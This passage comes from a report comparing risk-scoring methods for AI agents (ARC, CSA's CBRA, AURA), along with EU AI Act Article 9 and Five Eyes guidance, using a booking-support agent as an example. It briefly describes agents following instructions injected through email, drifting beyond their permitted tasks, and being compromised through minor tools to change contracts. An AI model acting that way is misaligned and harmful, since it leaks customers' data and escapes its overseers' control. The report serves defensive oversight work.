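- how it acts: autonomy, decision scope, action authority, and how far its actions build on one another
- what it can reach: system reach, control over other agents, data sensitivity, and the routes by which data can leave
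- how harm could grow or last: blast radius (how widely harm could spread), memory, reversibility, and the risk from combining data

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The scores then determine a tier:

| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
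| 2, medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high | Any dimension scores 3, or autonomy is L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

Autonomy levels L3 and L4 can also raise a borderline agent from low to medium. The average never affects the tier, because it is exactly 1 when every dimension scores 1, and if any dimension scores higher, that score already determines the tier. ARC therefore uses the highest score to set the tier, with an extra check on autonomy. Liu and colleagues chose this approach because they believe no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

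Under ARC, the support agent would be in Tier 3 because it has long-term memory, handles regulated personal data and can send data outside the company. The owners would have to fix all three problems to lower its tier, so removing only its long-term memory would leave it in Tier 3.

The rule also puts most agents in the upper tiers. In an illustration with seven types of agent, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is medium risk. Decision-support tools average 1.42 but are high risk because some handle regulated data.

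These scores are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. Even their own scores for agents that carry out purchases and payments don't match their rubric. They give these agents a 1 for action authority, but the rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. They also give them a 2 for memory while describing account history that lasts across sessions, which the rubric would rate 3. Correcting either score moves the agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The paper reports no test of whether higher tiers have more incidents or whether the recommended controls prevent incidents.

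Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four ratings instead:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system, permission is what the system can read and change, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one bad event. The method leaves out likelihood because it starts from the worst case. The results place each system in a low, medium or high risk tier, and higher tiers need more of the Alliance's 240-plus control objectives and stricter versions of them.

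The Alliance's rating scale is unclear. The Alliance mentions five points but defines only 1, 2 and 3. It rates an agent that can change access rules in live systems 3, 2, 3 and 3 and gives it a score of 48, but those ratings multiply to 54. No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a secondary account from Delegation Risk Framework, classes scores of 1 to 6 as low, 7 to 24 as medium and 25 or more as high, but it uses ratings from 1 to 4.

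Suppose the owners rate the support agent 2 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 2 for impact. The score is 36, which is high by those thresholds. Requiring human approval for sensitive actions might lower autonomy to 2 and the score to 24, which is medium. With this formula, unlike with ARC, a single improvement lowers the score. But any drop from 3 to 2 lowers it by a third, whether the new control prevents most of the harm or very little of it.

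The written descriptions may be more useful than the score produced by multiplying the four ratings. One of the Cloud Security Alliance's examples of medium risk is an online shop's support bot that answers customers and issues refunds under preset rules, because the company can correct its mistakes. This bot sounds much like the support agent, which ARC would put in its highest tier, so companies comparing agents need to use one method for all of them. The Alliance also sensibly advises keeping the four separate ratings, because two systems with the same score can pose very different risks.

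### Scoring single actions

An agent that mostly does harmless work may occasionally attempt something dangerous. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action so that only the risky ones need human attention. For each dimension *d*, such as privacy or reversibility, a language model or a person gives the action a risk score *s* between 0 and 1 in each relevant context *c*, such as an untrusted website. AURA then combines the scores:

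γ = Σ_d *u*_d (Σ_c *p*_c|d × *s*_c,d)

Normalised score = 100 × γ / Σ_d *u*_d

Here *u* is the weight of a dimension and *p* is the weight of a context within it, with the context weights adding up to 1. The normalised score is a weighted average from 0 to 100. As sample thresholds, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest automatically approving actions that score below 30, applying safeguards to those from 30 up to 60, and sending those that score 60 or more to a person.

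In the paper's one sample case, a web agent tries to submit a user's personal details to an untrusted site. The action scores 58, with the highest risks in consent (0.80) and autonomy (0.72). That is two points below the level at which an action goes to a person, so the agent can continue once it has confirmed the email address and verified the user.

A weighted average can hide a severe risk. Suppose an action scores 1.0 for reversibility, because nobody can undo it, and 0.1 on four other dimensions with equal weights. Its normalised score is only 28, so AURA's sample thresholds would approve it automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra provide a remedy in the form of a second measure of how concentrated the risk is:

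Concentration = 200 × σ

where σ is the weighted standard deviation of the individual scores. This action's concentration is 72 out of 100, and they recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the spread is high. The owners would need to build that review into the approval rule, because the sample thresholds use only the average. A simpler safeguard would send every irreversible action to a person, whatever its score.

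The thresholds also affect how staff spend their time. If the support agent attempts 2,000 actions a week and 5 percent of them score 60 or more, staff have 100 to review. At three minutes each, that takes five hours. With a lower threshold, staff catch more bad actions but have less time for each review, so the owners should compare the benefit of extra reviews with what else staff could do in those hours.

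Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models can answer the same request differently when it is reworded, which matters when a score is two points from a threshold. They don't compare AURA's scores with actual harm or with decisions by human experts. The owners could do this with little effort by running AURA on past actions and checking whether the ones that caused trouble scored higher.

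### Who can accept what remains

Any choice of controls leaves residual risk. In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) match responses to ranks, with the highest risks avoided, high ones transferred (for instance, through insurance), low ones reduced and the lowest accepted. This repeats the mistake of deciding by rank alone. T1 is a high risk, so this scheme would transfer it, but if a cheap control would stop most leaks, the owners should reduce it instead. Insurance would pay the company after a leak but would not retrieve the customers' records.

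Owners can also accept a risk by default. If they spend their 10 units on bulk edits, logging and memory checks, they have accepted T1 at its current level, even if nobody has signed anything. They should record that decision, along with the remaining probability and harm, the controls they are relying on, why they are going no further, who accepts the risk and when the acceptance expires.

That person should have the authority to pay for more controls or switch the agent off, and should answer for the result. A department head might accept occasional faulty bookings, but the company's directors should decide whether to accept a risk that could close it. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that Tier 3 agents may need approval from the board. However, directors can accept losses only on the company's behalf. Most of the harm from T1 would fall on customers, who haven't agreed to it, so the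 company's legal duties to them limit what anyone can accept.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act regulates residual risk directly. Article 9 requires providers, the companies that develop such a system or market it under their own name, to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. They must:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
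- evaluate those risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse
- take into account what they learn from monitoring the system after its release
- adopt targeted measures and test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance

Providers must judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall judgement accounts for small risks that add up to a large one, which can go unnoticed in a ranked list.

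Article 9 also ranks measures in order of preference. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore cannot just add a warning to the manual and declare the remaining risk acceptable when a design change is feasible, even if the warning is cheaper. The duty covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, which leaves some room for judgement.

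These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A booking company's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, but its owners could still adopt the overall judgement of residual risk.

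### Restricting agents to low-risk tasks

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published stricter advice, co-written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises companies to consider other solutions before adopting an agent, including dropping a low-value process altogether.

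Taken literally, this advice rules out the support agent as it stands, because the agent reads personal data and edits live bookings. The owners could start with an agent that only drafts answers to general questions, and add access to bookings later. The agencies recommend this kind of gradual deployment, in which an agent gains autonomy as evidence accumulates and loses some after failures. One of their scenarios involves a similar customer-support agent, which relies on old permission checks. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

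The agencies recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact ones, but they don't define "low-risk" with a score or threshold. An agent confined to low-risk tasks should seldom need such approval, but the requirement could still catch an agent that drifts beyond its permitted tasks, which the agencies explicitly want to prevent. They also insist that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

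Until standards and tests mature, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For the support agent, that favours tested backups and narrow permissions over another filter that an attacker may learn to evade. The guidance isn't binding, and some companies will reasonably conclude that an agent with good controls is worth the risk.

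### When to rate again

A decision about controls is only as current as the ratings behind it. Cloud Security Alliance advises scoring a supplier's system again at each contract renewal and after any material change, while Liu and colleagues list new integrations and wider data access among their triggers. For the support agent, at least the following events should prompt a new rating:

| Event | What may change | Example |
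|---|---|---|
| New model | Likelihood of any threat, in either direction | The new version resists injected emails but makes more faulty updates |
| New tool | Paths to harm and their cost | With a payment tool, a planted refund rule (T2) costs money immediately |
| New permission or data | The worst possible outcome | Access to passport details makes a leak (T1) more serious |
| Incident or near miss | Evidence about likelihood and controls | Attackers exploit the same flaw at another company |
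| Weaker control | Residual risk | Staff approve bulk edits within seconds, without reading them |
| New users or tasks | Who suffers harm, and how much | The agent starts to handle wheelchair requests |

Permissions need particular attention because they tend to grow in small steps. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did the work. Reviewing permissions on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, would help catch gradual changes that no single event reveals.

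The owners should also choose controls again after each new rating. Suppose a new model follows half as many injected instructions, so restricting outbound mail now cuts T1's expected loss by 25 instead of 50. With a budget of 15, the mail restriction and one cheaper control would cut expected loss by 55, while requiring confirmation for bulk edits and improving logging and memory checks would cut it by 60 and cost only 10. On expected loss alone, the owners should no longer choose the mail restriction. But the yearly chance of a ruinous leak has fallen only from about 5 to 2.5 percent, so if they keep their limit of 1 percent, they still need the mail restriction or another control that brings the risk below it.
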